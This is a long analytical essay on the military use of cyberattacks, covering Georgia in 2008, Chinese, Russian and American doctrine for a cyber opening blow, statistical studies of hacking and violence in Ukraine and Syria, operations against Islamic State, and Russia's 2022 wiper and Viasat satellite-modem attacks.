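Georgia's government could not prove that the Kremlin was behind the attacks. Georgia Update's *Russian Cyberwar on Georgia* (2008), a government report, blamed the Russian Business Network, a criminal group in St Petersburg, but conceded that only a criminal investigation could directly prove the Kremlin's involvement. Shadowserver thought the group had only hosted the command servers. In 2009 the head of Georgia's National Security Council said that Moscow had organised the attacks, but admitted that her evidence might not satisfy a criminal court. Some of the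 missing evidence may be permanently lost. A text published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, criticises Georgia's emergency response team for not keeping records of network traffic that investigators could have used.

In *Cyclones in cyberspace*, Deibert, Rohozinski and Crete-Nishihata (2012) considered whether the Russian state had planned the attacks, encouraged them, or played no part. They leaned towards a "cyber riot" that patriotic citizens, hackers and criminals organised on their own, according to *Cyclones in Cyberspace*, an iRevolutions blog post that quotes their article at length. That explanation fits the volunteer phase well, but it fits the first wave less well if the institute is right that the wave began on 7 August.

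White reports that after the war, Russian military officers complained of a poor performance in the information war and proposed creating "Information Troops". Critics of the proposal did not want to lose the advantages of using outsiders. The debate suggests that Russia valued its volunteer hackers, but that the army did not yet have its own force for this work.

### What the attacks changed

The attacks' clearest effect was to limit the Georgian government's ability to communicate with the world. Its main websites were down or unreliable during the days when foreign governments and journalists were deciding whom to believe. The effect inside Georgia was probably smaller, because only about 7% of people used the internet. White notes that Russia still failed to win international agreement with its version of events, and the attacks brought Georgia sympathy and technical help.

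Some of the disruption came from Georgia's own precautions. Electronic banking stopped for about ten days on the National Bank's orders, much longer than a typical flood attack would have lasted. The government also blocked Russian websites and television broadcasts to control information, and Deibert and his colleagues found that this filtering caused confusion and panic.

The Cyber Consequences Unit said the attacks had also disrupted email, landlines and mobile phones. It is hard to know how much of the disruption hacking caused, because some of Caucasus Network's infrastructure ran through the war zone and the fighting physically cut connections.

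The evidence for an effect on the battlefield is much weaker. The institute concluded that the attacks "significantly impeded" Georgia's response to the invasion. But members of Georgia's military, government and defence ministry told White in 2017 interviews that the attacks had added to the chaos without significantly affecting military decisions. Their memories may have been inaccurate after nine years, but they had little reason to play down a Russian attack. Korns and Kastenberg write that Georgia routed part of its strategic command and control through the United States, but the services they name are public websites and news pages, which an army does not need for giving orders.

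Russia would very probably have defeated Georgia about as quickly if every Georgian website had stayed online. Its mechanised forces beat a more lightly armed opponent in the main ground battle, while its navy blockaded the coast and its aircraft bombed Georgian territory. Russia had no need for hackers comparable to Israel's in 2007, when Israeli jets had to get past Syria's air defences and disabling those defences could have decided whether the raid succeeded.

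Statistics cannot show whether the cyberattacks affected the fighting. Kostyuk and Zhukov, who measured the relation between the two in later wars, explain in *Invisible Digital Front* why they left Georgia out. The war lasted only five days, so the number of cyberattacks varied too little to compare busy periods with quiet ones. The bombing and ground fighting happened at almost the same time as the hacking, so they could not separate the effect of the hacking. Even a clear result might not apply to other conflicts, because wars between states last a few years on average.

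## Military doctrines for a cyber opening blow, 1990s to 2026

The hackers who attacked Georgia in 2008 did little for the Russian army. But by then, military writers in China, Russia and the United States had spent more than a decade describing a more ambitious use of hacking and jamming. They wanted to attack an enemy's networks at the start of a war and paralyse its forces before the main fighting began.

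A modern force spreads its sensors, commanders and weapons over hundreds of kilometres and relies on networks to connect them. If the networks fail, the ships, aircraft and missile batteries remain, but each crew knows only what it can detect for itself, and orders arrive late or not at all. The attacker then has hours or days to bomb airfields or land troops while the defending units can't help one another. Paralysing a force this way is much harder than what Israel attempted in 2007, when it had to get eight jets across one country's defences on one night, because the cyber attack must affect a large part of a national force and last until the slower conventional attack succeeds.

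The idea of a cyber opening blow became popular after the Gulf War of 1991. American aircraft and missiles hit Iraqi command posts, telephone exchanges and power stations from the first night, and the ground campaign that followed took 100 hours. John Warden, an American air force colonel who helped plan the bombing, later argued that attacking a state's leadership and essential systems could paralyse it without first destroying its army. In 1993 John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND, an American research organisation, predicted in *Cyberwar Is Coming!* that armies would increasingly fight to disrupt each other's information systems. But bombs had done most of the damage in Iraq, so the war was weak evidence that cyber attacks could do the same.

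SWP, a German foreign policy institute, described in 2023 how expectations of what cyberattacks could achieve had shrunk. In the 1990s many writers feared a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", in which hackers would shut down a country's power and economy without physical force. Sceptics such as Martin Libicki replied that a cyberattack cannot disarm an enemy, let alone destroy it. Since the mid-2000s, strategists have more often treated hacking as support for conventional forces.

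### China: attacking the enemy's system

Around 2000 Major General Dai Qingmin, who ran the electronic warfare department of China's general staff, promoted what he called integrated network and electronic warfare. He wanted to use jamming to stop an enemy from collecting and passing on information, and hacking to disrupt the computers that process it. Each method would cover the other's weaknesses. If a radar was out of the jammers' range, for example, an intruder in the command post's software might still corrupt the radar's reports. Chinese military writers placed such attacks early in a campaign because they thought a force had to control information before it could control the air and sea.

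Jeffrey Engstrom of RAND analysed the later and broader form of this thinking in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018). He found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, sees modern war as a contest between two "operational systems", each made up of command, reconnaissance, firepower, information and support. To win, a force does not have to destroy every enemy unit, only to stop the enemy's system from working. Engstrom identified four kinds of target:

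- the flow of information, for example the data links between a radar and a missile battery;
- the system's essential parts, such as its command posts and reconnaissance;
- the structure that joins those parts, including its physical nodes;
- the tempo at which the enemy can find a target, decide, strike and assess the result.

Missiles can attack all four as well as code can. A missile that destroys a satellite ground station interrupts the flow of information, and the station may take far longer to recover than it would from a hack. The theory therefore does not show how much of the opening blow the PLA would assign to hackers. Engstrom also worked from Chinese military publications, which are better evidence of what officers learn than of what war plans contain.

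China has twice reorganised the forces that would carry out such attacks. At the end of 2015 it combined its space, cyber and electronic warfare units into a Strategic Support Force. In April 2024 it dissolved that force and created separate Aerospace, Cyberspace and Information Support Forces, which answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. The Cyberspace Force took over the hacking units, while the Information Support Force runs and protects the PLA's own networks. China's leaders may have thought the combined force served the rest of the military badly, or they may have wanted closer control of each part. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have never tested the theory in one.

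### Volt Typhoon

The best public evidence that China is preparing for a cyber opening blow is the activity of a hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. In May 2023 the company reported that this Chinese state-sponsored group had entered infrastructure networks in the United States, including on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In February 2024 American agencies added that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The intruders mostly used administrative tools already on the machines, which made their activity hard to distinguish from the staff's.

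The agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers were pre-positioning themselves to cause disruption. Water and power companies hold few secrets that would justify years of spying, and the intruders had looked for ways to move from office computers to the systems that control machinery.

In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy*, Sutton (2026) told Congress that China's pre-positioning would enable it to disrupt military logistics and delay deployments. This would matter most in a war over Taiwan, because American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific, and many would depend on civilian ports, railways and electricity to leave home. A delay of a few days might be enough if China could land an army on Taiwan in that time. SWP cites research that identifies logistics as a promising wartime target because the systems are often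 civilian and less secure than military ones. Sutton also attributed the same purpose to a second Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, but this is less convincing because the group is known mainly for spying on telephone companies.

China has publicly denied any connection with Volt Typhoon. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on American accounts, that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, which the Americans present took as an admission and a warning about Taiwan.

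The Volt Typhoon intrusions are good evidence of intent and access, but much weaker evidence that a cyber opening blow would work. No public evidence shows that the group has disrupted anything. To delay an army, the hackers would have to learn how the equipment at each site works and cause failures that staff could not quickly reverse by hand, in many places at once and when the PLA needed it. SWP notes that such attacks are difficult to coordinate because a modern society runs on thousands of different control systems.

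### Russia: information confrontation and the initial period of war

Russian officers seldom use the word "cyber" for their own operations. They write about *information confrontation*, which continues in peacetime and includes technical attacks on networks and data as well as psychological attacks on what soldiers, citizens and leaders believe. Under this concept, the flooding of Georgia's government websites and the pictures of Saakashvili beside Hitler were parts of one effort.

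A second Russian idea, the *initial period of war*, explains the interest in opening blows. Soviet theorists were already studying the first days and weeks of wars before June 1941, when Germany attacked by surprise and destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. After the attack, many concluded that a country might lose, or nearly lose, a war before it had finished mobilising.

In 2013 two retired officers, Sergei Chekinov and Sergei Bogdanov, applied this idea to modern technology in *Military Thought*, the defence ministry's journal. They expected a future war to begin with a long campaign of propaganda and deception. Hacking and jamming would then prepare the way for precision missiles, which would do most of the destruction alongside attacks by aircraft. Ground troops would come last to deal with any remaining resistance. The article was a forecast and does not show that Russia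 had a force able to carry it out.

By 2022, Russian hackers had shown some of the skill needed for a cyber opening blow by causing two power cuts in Ukraine, in 2015 and 2016. Each lasted only hours, and neither opened the way for an offensive. According to SWP, many intelligence agencies nevertheless expected the full invasion to begin with a digital first strike on electricity, communications and ministries. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, predicted that cyber operations would help the army more modestly, through spying, disruption, deception and psychological pressure. Russia did open with cyberattacks, but they failed to cripple Ukraine's command.

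### The United States: Nitro Zeus and Libya

American doctrine classes a cyberattack as a form of "fires", the military term for the use of weapons against a target. The Joint Chiefs' 2018 manual on cyberspace operations tells commanders to synchronise such attacks with bombs and artillery. A companion manual of 2020 covers the electromagnetic spectrum, the frequencies that radars, radios and jammers share. Its goal is enough control of the spectrum, at a given time and place, for American forces to operate without prohibitive interference. This aim is more limited than paralysing a whole army, and closer to what Israel needed over Syria.

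Nitro Zeus was the most ambitious American plan to become public. David Sanger and Mark Mazzetti reported in the New York Times in 2016 that the Obama administration had prepared it in case diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme failed and war followed. It was meant to disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid. Thousands of people worked on it, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, and the preparations included placing hidden software in Iranian networks. The administration set the plan aside after the 2015 nuclear deal.

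In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion*, Kostyuk and Gartzke describe Nitro Zeus as an alternative to full-scale war, which would make it a substitute for force. Shutting down the power grid and communications fits that description, since a president might hope to coerce Iran that way. But disabling air defences achieves little unless aircraft are coming, so that part of the plan looks like an enabling operation. Nitro Zeus is probably best seen as a set of options that a president could have used either as a substitute for force or to enable it.

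In 2011, American officials had too little time for such preparation before the bombing of Libya. According to Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker of the New York Times, they considered breaking into the Libyan government's networks and cutting military communications, so that early-warning radars could not pass information to missile batteries. The uprising against Muammar Gaddafi had begun in mid-February and the bombing started on 19 March, which left them about a month to prepare the cyberattack and settle their worries about precedent and Congress.

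American and British vessels opened the 2011 campaign in Libya with missiles rather than a cyberattack, firing more than 110 cruise missiles at air defence sites on the first night. The coalition lost no crewed aircraft to Libyan fire during the campaign. A cyberattack might have reduced the number of missiles needed and perhaps saved some lives on the ground, but it could hardly have made the aircraft much safer.

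Schmitt and Shanker reported a similar decision a few weeks later. Planners suggested a small network attack to stop Pakistani radars from detecting the helicopters on the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Commanders instead relied on helicopters designed to avoid radar, which reached his house without the network attack. Because the United States had another option in both cases, these two rejected plans can't show how much a cyber operation would help an attacker without cruise missiles or stealthy helicopters.

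### From an option to a routine part of planning

In 2018 the US military gained the authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which eased some legal doubts. The Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy concluded from experience since then that cyber capabilities have little deterrent effect on their own and are most effective alongside other instruments of national power. The passage is about deterring enemies, and the other instruments include diplomacy and sanctions as well as military force, but commentators often quote it as an official finding that cyber works best as a force multiplier.

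Officials became more confident after the operations against Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told senators that the military now treated a cyber capability like a kinetic one and was "not sprinkling cyber on", according to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*. At the same hearing, Brigadier General Ryan Messer described a new "non-kinetic effects cell" in the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The cell's job is to bring cyber and other non-kinetic effects into the planning and execution of operations worldwide. Messer said the staff had developed it over the previous six months, so it probably had no part in planning the strike on Iran in June 2025.

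Such a cell could keep planners from choosing the date and route of a raid before they ask for a cyber operation. By that point, the hackers may have no access to the right network and no time to get it, as in Libya. Sutton told a 2026 conference that cyber has to be in operational plans from the beginning, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

The Pentagon promised a new strategy along these lines. Sutton told Congress in April that she expected to complete it in the summer, according to The Record's *New Defense Department cyber strategy imminent, official says*. In early September, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported that release was days away. No published version had appeared by early December 2026. The strategy's expected priorities were to integrate cyber into every kind of warfare, gain an advantage over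 adversaries in cyberspace, and reorganise the cyber forces. Defense One also found a contractor's job advertisement that mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort but did not list them.

Cyber forces may not be able to deliver what planners want. Otto's *Pentagon cyber chief* (2026) quotes Sutton telling a conference in late September that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have." In the January hearing transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan* (2026), she admitted that the military had struggled to recruit the right people and keep its best operators. It had also moved staff through cyber posts as generalists, and the reforms are meant to let them specialise for a whole career. Senator Jacky Rosen complained that the new National Defense Strategy mentioned cyber in only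 three places. CFR's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran and the Threats*, a commentary from an American foreign policy institute, doubts that Cyber Command could support a war while stepping up its separate campaigns against foreign hackers.

American hackers have not publicly shown that they can paralyse a major power either. Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were close to ideal cases for enabling operations, and that she would not generalise from them to a war with China. Operation Glowing Symphony, an earlier campaign, ran into difficulties even against a much weaker enemy, the Islamic State. According to SWP, the group used digital services in dozens of countries, so the Americans had to coordinate with other governments, and it quickly rebuilt what the Americans took down.

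### Do such plans encourage striking first?

Plans for an opening blow could make war more likely. The digital technology that makes a force stronger also gives its enemies a reason to attack early, a problem the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls the *capability/vulnerability paradox*. Her argument depends on several premises, each open to dispute.

The case for a cyber opening blow starts from the claim that networks make a force much more effective. Few people deny this, but the incentive to attack depends on how badly the force would fight without them. An army that has practised with paper maps and field telephones loses less effectiveness when its networks fail than one that has forgotten how to use them.

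The next premise is that digital dependence creates vulnerability. If a hundred units share one network, an enemy can weaken them all by attacking it. But a network can also give messages more routes, as in the newer air defences that Mattes describes. Dependence is most dangerous when everything passes through a few points that nobody can replace quickly.

Schneider's argument also depends on attacks on those points working better at the start of a war than later. SWP gives good reasons to think they do. Attackers lose tools and access as they use them, and replacements may take weeks or months, so their stock shrinks as the war continues. Electronic warfare may also cut the connection that hackers need to control their software. But the same fragility makes the opening blow unreliable, because a routine update or a changed setting could disable the tools the day before.

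The less reliable an opening blow is, the less reason it gives a country to start a war that might never have come. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country would lose 150 units in a war if neither side's opening blow worked, 100 if its own did, and 200 if the enemy's did. If blows always work, attacking now means losing 100, while waiting means an expected loss of 200 times the probability that the enemy will attack. Attacking has the lower expected loss if that probability is above 50%. If blows work half the time, the expected loss is 125 from attacking and 175 times the probability from waiting, so the threshold rises to about 71%. If they work one time in five, it is 87.5%.

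Finally, leaders must see these incentives and act on them. A country that depends on its networks may fear losing them and attack while they still work, and its opponent may expect this and attack first. But leaders also care about blame, allies and escalation. In Schneider's own study of American war games between 2011 and 2016, players generally held back from cyberattacks until conventional fighting had begun. Players may be more cautious than frightened leaders in a real crisis, or less cautious because nobody dies if they make a mistake.

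Political attitudes may be changing. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* describes the White House cyber strategy of March 2026 as a major departure because it prioritises disrupting adversaries before they can act. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* describes it as the next step in a policy that began in 2018. Either way, disrupting a hacking group in peacetime is very different from disabling an enemy's air defences, and a government could regularly disrupt hacking groups without becoming more ready to start a war.

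Pre-positioning may be the more serious danger. A government that finds foreign hackers in its power companies' networks cannot easily tell whether they are preparing for an attack next week or for a war that may never happen. If it assumes the worst in a crisis, it may strike first. But access can go unused for a long time. Volt Typhoon kept some access for five years without any known disruption, and the United States shelved Nitro Zeus once the nuclear deal removed the reason for it.

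## The first measurements of cyberattacks' effect on fighting, 2011 to 2021

By the mid-2010s, the wars in Ukraine and Syria had produced enough publicly known hacking for researchers to measure its effect on the fighting, instead of arguing from single cases such as the raid on Syria's reactor. Nadiya Kostyuk co-wrote two of the first statistical studies, which found that cyberattacks and physical attacks were mostly independent of each other. But both studies relied on public records, which are likely to miss a secret operation that helps a single strike.

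### Counting attacks in Ukraine

For *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov collected data on 1,841 cyberattacks from the conflict in Ukraine between August 2013 and February 2016. They used news reports, hackers' own announcements and traffic data from Arbor Networks, the company that had measured the floods against Georgia. They also used 17 Ukrainian, Russian, separatist and international sources to record 26,289 acts of violence from February 2014 onward in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed rebels were fighting the government. To reduce false reports, they kept only events that appeared in more than one source.

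Most of the cyberattacks were simple. Denial-of-service attacks made up 27%, and another 23% collected sound, video or location data, often from hacked security cameras. One volunteer group, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, carried out 76% of the attacks in the dataset. The dataset therefore mainly records what Ukrainian volunteers did and contains much less about Russia's intelligence services.

Kostyuk and Zhukov asked whether cyberattacks could coerce an enemy into fighting less. If one side's attacks reduced the other side's violence over the following days, coercion had worked. If violence rose, the attacks had provoked the enemy. If violence did not change, the attacks were either ineffective or irrelevant to the fighting.

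They used a method called vector autoregression, which predicts each day's events from those of the days before. It covered four daily counts: violence by each side and cyberattacks by each side. If the model looks back only one day, its equation for rebel violence is

Rₜ = a + b₁Rₜ₋₁ + b₂Gₜ₋₁ + b₃Hₜ₋₁ + b₄Kₜ₋₁ + other terms

Here R is the number of rebel attacks, G the number of government operations, H the number of pro-rebel cyberattacks and K the number of pro-Kyiv cyberattacks. The subscript t means today and t−1 yesterday. The other terms include a long-term trend, random variation, and adjustments for holidays, elections and ceasefires, which might affect both hacking and fighting.

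The number b₄ measures coercion, since it relates Ukrainian hacking to what the rebels did next. An enabling operation would show up in b₃, because if rebel hackers helped their own side attack, more rebel attacks should follow their hacking. Kostyuk and Zhukov tested each link by checking whether adding past cyberattacks to a model that already included past violence improved its predictions of violence. Statisticians call this a *Granger causality test*, although it tests prediction and cannot prove causation.

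The main test covered the nine months of heaviest fighting, from May 2014 to February 2015. In the table, p is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed.

| Earlier events | Later events | Possible meaning of a link | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel violence | Government violence | Retaliation | below 0.01 |
| Government violence | Rebel violence | Retaliation | below 0.01 |
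| Pro-Kyiv cyberattacks | Rebel violence | Coercion or provocation | 0.23 |
| Pro-rebel cyberattacks | Government violence | Coercion or provocation | 0.76 |
| Pro-Kyiv cyberattacks | Government violence | Support for own side | 0.48 |
| Pro-rebel cyberattacks | Rebel violence | Support for own side | 0.10 |

Rebels responded immediately when government violence rose, while the government's response to rebel attacks peaked about two days later, perhaps because the Ukrainian army's command was slow. But cyberattacks by either side explained at most 2% of the variation in the other side's violence.

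Violence did not significantly predict later cyberattacks either, with p-values from 0.17 to 0.71 in the four tests. The two groups of hackers did not respond to each other. The lowest p-value for any link between hacking and violence was 0.10, for rebel cyberattacks followed by rebel violence, the pattern expected if hackers were supporting an offensive. But with eight tests of such links, chance alone would often produce a p-value that low.

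When Kostyuk and Zhukov counted events by week over nearly two years, some tests did find links between hacking and violence, in both directions. They still considered their findings unchanged. That is reasonable for coercion, since weekly counts are more likely to pick up slow changes that affect both hacking and violence. But the weekly results make it harder to rule out a weak connection.

They found similarly negligible links in Syria, where they compared 682 cyberattacks with 9,282 acts of violence between March 2011 and July 2016. They were more cautious about Syria because they had no interviews there and tested only the government's side and the main rebel opposition. That left out the United States and Russia, which had the most capable hackers in the war.

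### What the counts could not detect

The study is good evidence that frequent, low-level cyberattacks did not coerce anyone in Ukraine, but much weaker evidence that no cyber operation helped a military attack.

The study measured the number of violent acts, which an enabling operation may leave unchanged. For example, malware that took location data from the phones of Ukrainian artillery troops might have helped the rebels hit more guns with the same number of bombardments. The researchers also couldn't locate most cyberattacks, so they compared national totals of hacking with violence across the whole Donbas. If hackers had cut one town's communications before an assault, the effect would have been mixed with that day's fighting in the rest of the region.

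A few useful operations would also be hard to detect among hundreds of useless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one cyberattack in a hundred supported an offensive and led to ten more violent acts the next day. The average effect would be a tenth of an act per cyberattack, in a region that recorded about 36 violent acts a day.

The selection of events made this problem worse. Kostyuk and Zhukov left out operations whose intensity did not vary over time, because these could not explain daily changes. This made sense for their method, but it removed operations that could have helped an army plan, including Snake and Potao Express, two long-running espionage campaigns against Ukraine. The most serious cyberattack in the records, the power cut of December 2015, happened after the main test period.

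The study examined Ukraine partly because its hackers often claimed responsibility, which made attacks easier to date and attribute. This helps in studying coercion, since a victim has to know what the attacker wants. But it is a serious drawback in studying enabling operations, because an intruder who has blinded a radar has good reason to stay quiet until the aircraft have left.

### Why the hackers were out of step

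One obstacle is that an intrusion takes a long time to prepare, while the battle it is meant to influence may change within hours. Hackers outside the army may not learn what is happening at the front in time to help. In 2023, SWP still listed malware development and the different speeds of cyber and conventional operations among the obstacles to joint warfare.

But long preparation cannot explain most of the Ukrainian results. Kostyuk and Zhukov acknowledge that lead time is less of a barrier to routine floods of traffic, the most common attacks in their data. Volunteers could have flooded a website on the morning of an offensive if someone had told them the offensive was coming.

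Poor coordination is a better explanation, at least on the Ukrainian side. Eugene Dokukin, who led the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, said in an interview that he regularly sent the SBU, Ukraine's security service, intelligence from hacked cameras. He had also offered to cooperate, without success. The service may have been wary because the group's hacking was illegal, or may have given cyber operations a low priority. His group said it attacked every day, and from September 2014 pro-Ukrainian hackers made a steady two to four attacks a day, a pattern unlikely to match the rises and falls of the war.

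Other interviewees suggested further reasons. Ukraine's government lacked money and staff for cyber operations, many of the country's industrial systems were old and offline, and only 44% of Ukrainians used the internet. These reasons do not explain Russia's behaviour well, since Russia had more resources and close ties to hackers, and had managed to reach Ukraine's power grid. Some experts thought Russia had not seriously tried to disrupt Ukraine's networks, because it could already listen in on them and did not want to lose that access. Most of the Russians the researchers approached refused to speak on the record, so this account of Russia's motives comes largely from outsiders.

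Kostyuk and Zhukov compared coordinating hacking with fighting to coordinating aircraft with ground troops in the First World War. Armies then used aircraft for reconnaissance but could not yet make full use of them for bombing or close support, which became devastating about 25 years later. On this view, cyber forces were at an early stage rather than a failure.

The comparison with early air power is less favourable to cyber forces than it seems. According to *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024), airmen had discovered nearly all the missions of a modern air force by 1918, within 15 years of the first powered flight. In the battle of Saint-Mihiel that year, the American officer Billy Mitchell brought these missions together under a single command. A long, intense war drove this progress, and cyber forces had experienced nothing similar by 2016. Early air reconnaissance was also valuable in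 itself, because airmen made artillery more accurate by reporting where its shells were landing. A hacked camera can do the same.

### Rival states, 2000 to 2010

Kostyuk and Gartzke asked more broadly whether states use hacking to support force or to replace it. They compared cyber and conventional disputes between rival states from 2000 to 2010. Rivals are hostile to each other but fight only some of the time, so researchers can compare periods of fighting with periods of relative peace. Rivals should hack each other more when they fight if hacking supports force, and more when they hold back from fighting if it replaces force.

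Neither pattern was common, but *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* reports an indirect connection between cyber conflict and conventional war through internet access. As a country becomes more connected, it takes part in more cyber conflict, both as attacker and as victim. The economic changes that accompany greater connectivity also make information more valuable and conquered land less so, which reduces the appeal of conventional war. The paper calls this *indirect substitution*.

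A country's cyber disputes could increase while its armed disputes fall, even if no leader chose to replace soldiers with hackers. Suppose internet use rises from 10% to 70% of the population over a decade, while cyber disputes increase from one a year to six and armed disputes fall from four to two. Both changes in disputes may have happened because the country became richer and more connected.

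The study measures how often states combined the two methods but not how much they gained from doing so. An operation that governments attempt only a few times in a decade can still decide whether a raid succeeds. Kostyuk and Gartzke say Russia's hacking in Georgia complemented its use of force, but they treat individual cases like this as exceptions to the general pattern. Their data also end early. The US military set up Cyber Command only in 2010, and Kostyuk and Gartzke expected states to combine hacking and force more often as armies became better at coordinating them.

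### Glowing Symphony

In 2016 the United States began a much more organised cyber campaign against Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, wanted to disrupt the group's command and control, finances, recruitment and hold over the population, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM's First Combat Operation*. The best-documented part of the campaign was Operation Glowing Symphony, which attacked the group's propaganda and media networks.

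The published orders show that Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY took about six months to prepare. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) traces it from May 2016, when the military ordered the creation of a special task force, to the operation's authorisation on 8 November. During that time, the task force mapped Islamic State's networks and found ten key points that would give it access to or control over the group's accounts, domains and financial transactions, according to Air University's *February Doctrine Paragon*. The military also had to resolve objections from the CIA, the FBI and the State Department before the operation could start.

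Internal reviews were positive about the results but critical of the process. According to The Washington Times (2020), assessments after 30 and 120 days found that the operation had "successfully contested ISIL in the information domain". CyberScoop found that the same set of documents included complaints that checking targets took too long and that cabinet-level discussions had delayed some missions. Another review, in papers that the National Security Archive obtained, warned that Cyber Command would have limited effect on the group unless the Pentagon changed its policies.

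Outside evidence of the effect is suggestive but not conclusive. Martelle cites the researcher Audrey Alexander, who tracked English-language extremist activity on Twitter. That activity repeatedly fell and recovered during 2016, then dropped sharply in November and did not recover in the following months. The timing fits the operation, but the drop may also reflect Twitter's removal of extremist accounts and Islamic State's loss of territory and people.

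It is less clear that Glowing Symphony enabled any physical attack. Its plan has a section on coordinating "fires", but that term covers cyberattacks as well as artillery and air strikes. Martelle (2019) later wrote that the operation did involve coordination with kinetic operations, but the orders he had analysed are too heavily redacted to show what this meant in practice. A commentary republished by History News Network distinguishes the operation's attacks on propaganda from the task force's support for fighting on the ground, which is much less well documented.

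### Cyber support on the battlefield

Two other operations against Islamic State fit the definition of enabling more closely. In February 2016, Cyber Command used denial-of-service attacks to disrupt the group's communications while US-backed forces recaptured the Syrian town of Shaddadi, according to The Cipher Brief. The ground forces probably also benefited from American air strikes, so it is hard to say how much the disruption contributed.

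General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition against Islamic State in 2017, described the other operation in more detail. According to *US, Coalition Forces Used Cyberattacks to Hunt Down ISIS Command Posts* (2018), his forces had found the group's main command post in part of the Euphrates valley but not its alternates. They used cyber and space capabilities to make the main post unusable. When the leaders moved, the coalition found the alternate posts and bombed them before returning to the main one.

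This gives an unusually clear idea of what would have happened otherwise. The obvious alternative was to bomb the main post at once. Townsend expected the coalition would then have lost track of the enemy for a while. Bombing might also have killed the people who would have led the coalition to the other sites. Hacking or jamming could therefore do something that a bomb could not, although Townsend did not say how much hacking and jamming each contributed.

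Kostyuk and Zhukov's method would probably have missed this operation even if their data had covered it. No one announced it at the time, and Townsend described it publicly only in May 2018. It would also have counted as a single cyberattack, followed by a few of the war's thousands of air strikes.

The operation does support their argument about the difficulty of coordination. It took a couple of weeks to organise and lasted less than a week, even though the enemy could barely resist in cyberspace or in the air. C4ISRNET's *Army leaders need more payoff from cyber* (2018) attributes part of the delay to the need for permission from national governments, coalition partners and commanders at several levels, who each controlled some of the capabilities. Townsend said that against an opponent such as Russia, the military would have to organise operations like this in minutes or hours and keep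 them going for days or weeks.

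## Russia's cyber campaign in the full invasion of Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 let analysts watch a major cyber power attempt an opening cyber strike in a large war. Intelligence agencies had expected one, and a few experts thought hacking might make an invasion unnecessary. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, found it hard to see why Russia would send tanks when missiles, or perhaps a "destructive cyber onslaught", would be cheaper and easier to control. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study from an American research institute, quotes Giles and also NATO researchers who saw the cyberattacks as part of a "thunder run" meant to cause enough chaos to avoid a long war.

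Russia's hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems and released a wave of *wipers*, malicious software that erases data or makes devices unusable. But most later assessments found that the hacking had made little difference to the fighting.

### The wave of wipers

On 23 February, the day before the invasion, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, attacked government, IT, energy and financial organisations with data-wiping malware. *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022) is the most detailed public evaluation of what followed, and was written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Using figures from Microsoft, which was helping to defend Ukrainian networks, it reports that the attackers targeted hundreds of systems on 23 February and 22 organisations in the first week of the war.

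This was far more than anyone had recorded before. Talos, a security company, had listed only eight important wiper incidents worldwide between 2012 and 2018. But the attacks soon became less frequent. Microsoft detected about three a week over the next five weeks, one a week from mid-April to late June, and almost none in August and September. Mandiant, another security company, counted attacks instead of victims and found a similar decline, from five in the first week to one between June and September.

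Accounts conflict on how much damage the cyberattacks did. The director of Ukraine's cybersecurity agency claimed in July 2022 that no cyberattack had destroyed a database. Microsoft found that the attackers had permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems in dozens of organisations, but described the effect on the victims' work as limited. Bateman thinks the first wave may have added to the general confusion of the invasion. After a few weeks, one wiper attack a week was trivial compared with thousands of artillery shells.

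### How the hackers disabled Viasat's modems

Viasat, an American company, owns KA-SAT, a satellite that provides internet access across Europe. The network's operators manage each customer's modem remotely from the ground. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two simultaneous attacks.

The first was a flood of traffic from modems inside Ukraine, which began at 5:02 a.m. Kyiv time on 24 February and made it hard for other modems to stay connected. As staff forced the hostile modems offline, others took their place.

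For the second, the hackers entered the part of the network that operators use to manage modems. Without having to tamper with the satellite, they sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. A company official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the attackers had used the "normal function" of the management system.

Modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over 45 minutes, starting at about 6:15 a.m. Many accounts say the hack happened an hour before the invasion, which matches the start of the flood more closely than the loss of most of the modems.

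The attack disconnected most of this consumer service's active modems in Ukraine. It cut off several thousand customers there and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. It also cut the remote connection to 5,800 German wind turbines, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022), although they kept turning. A factory reset could restore the modems, but customers could not do this themselves, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

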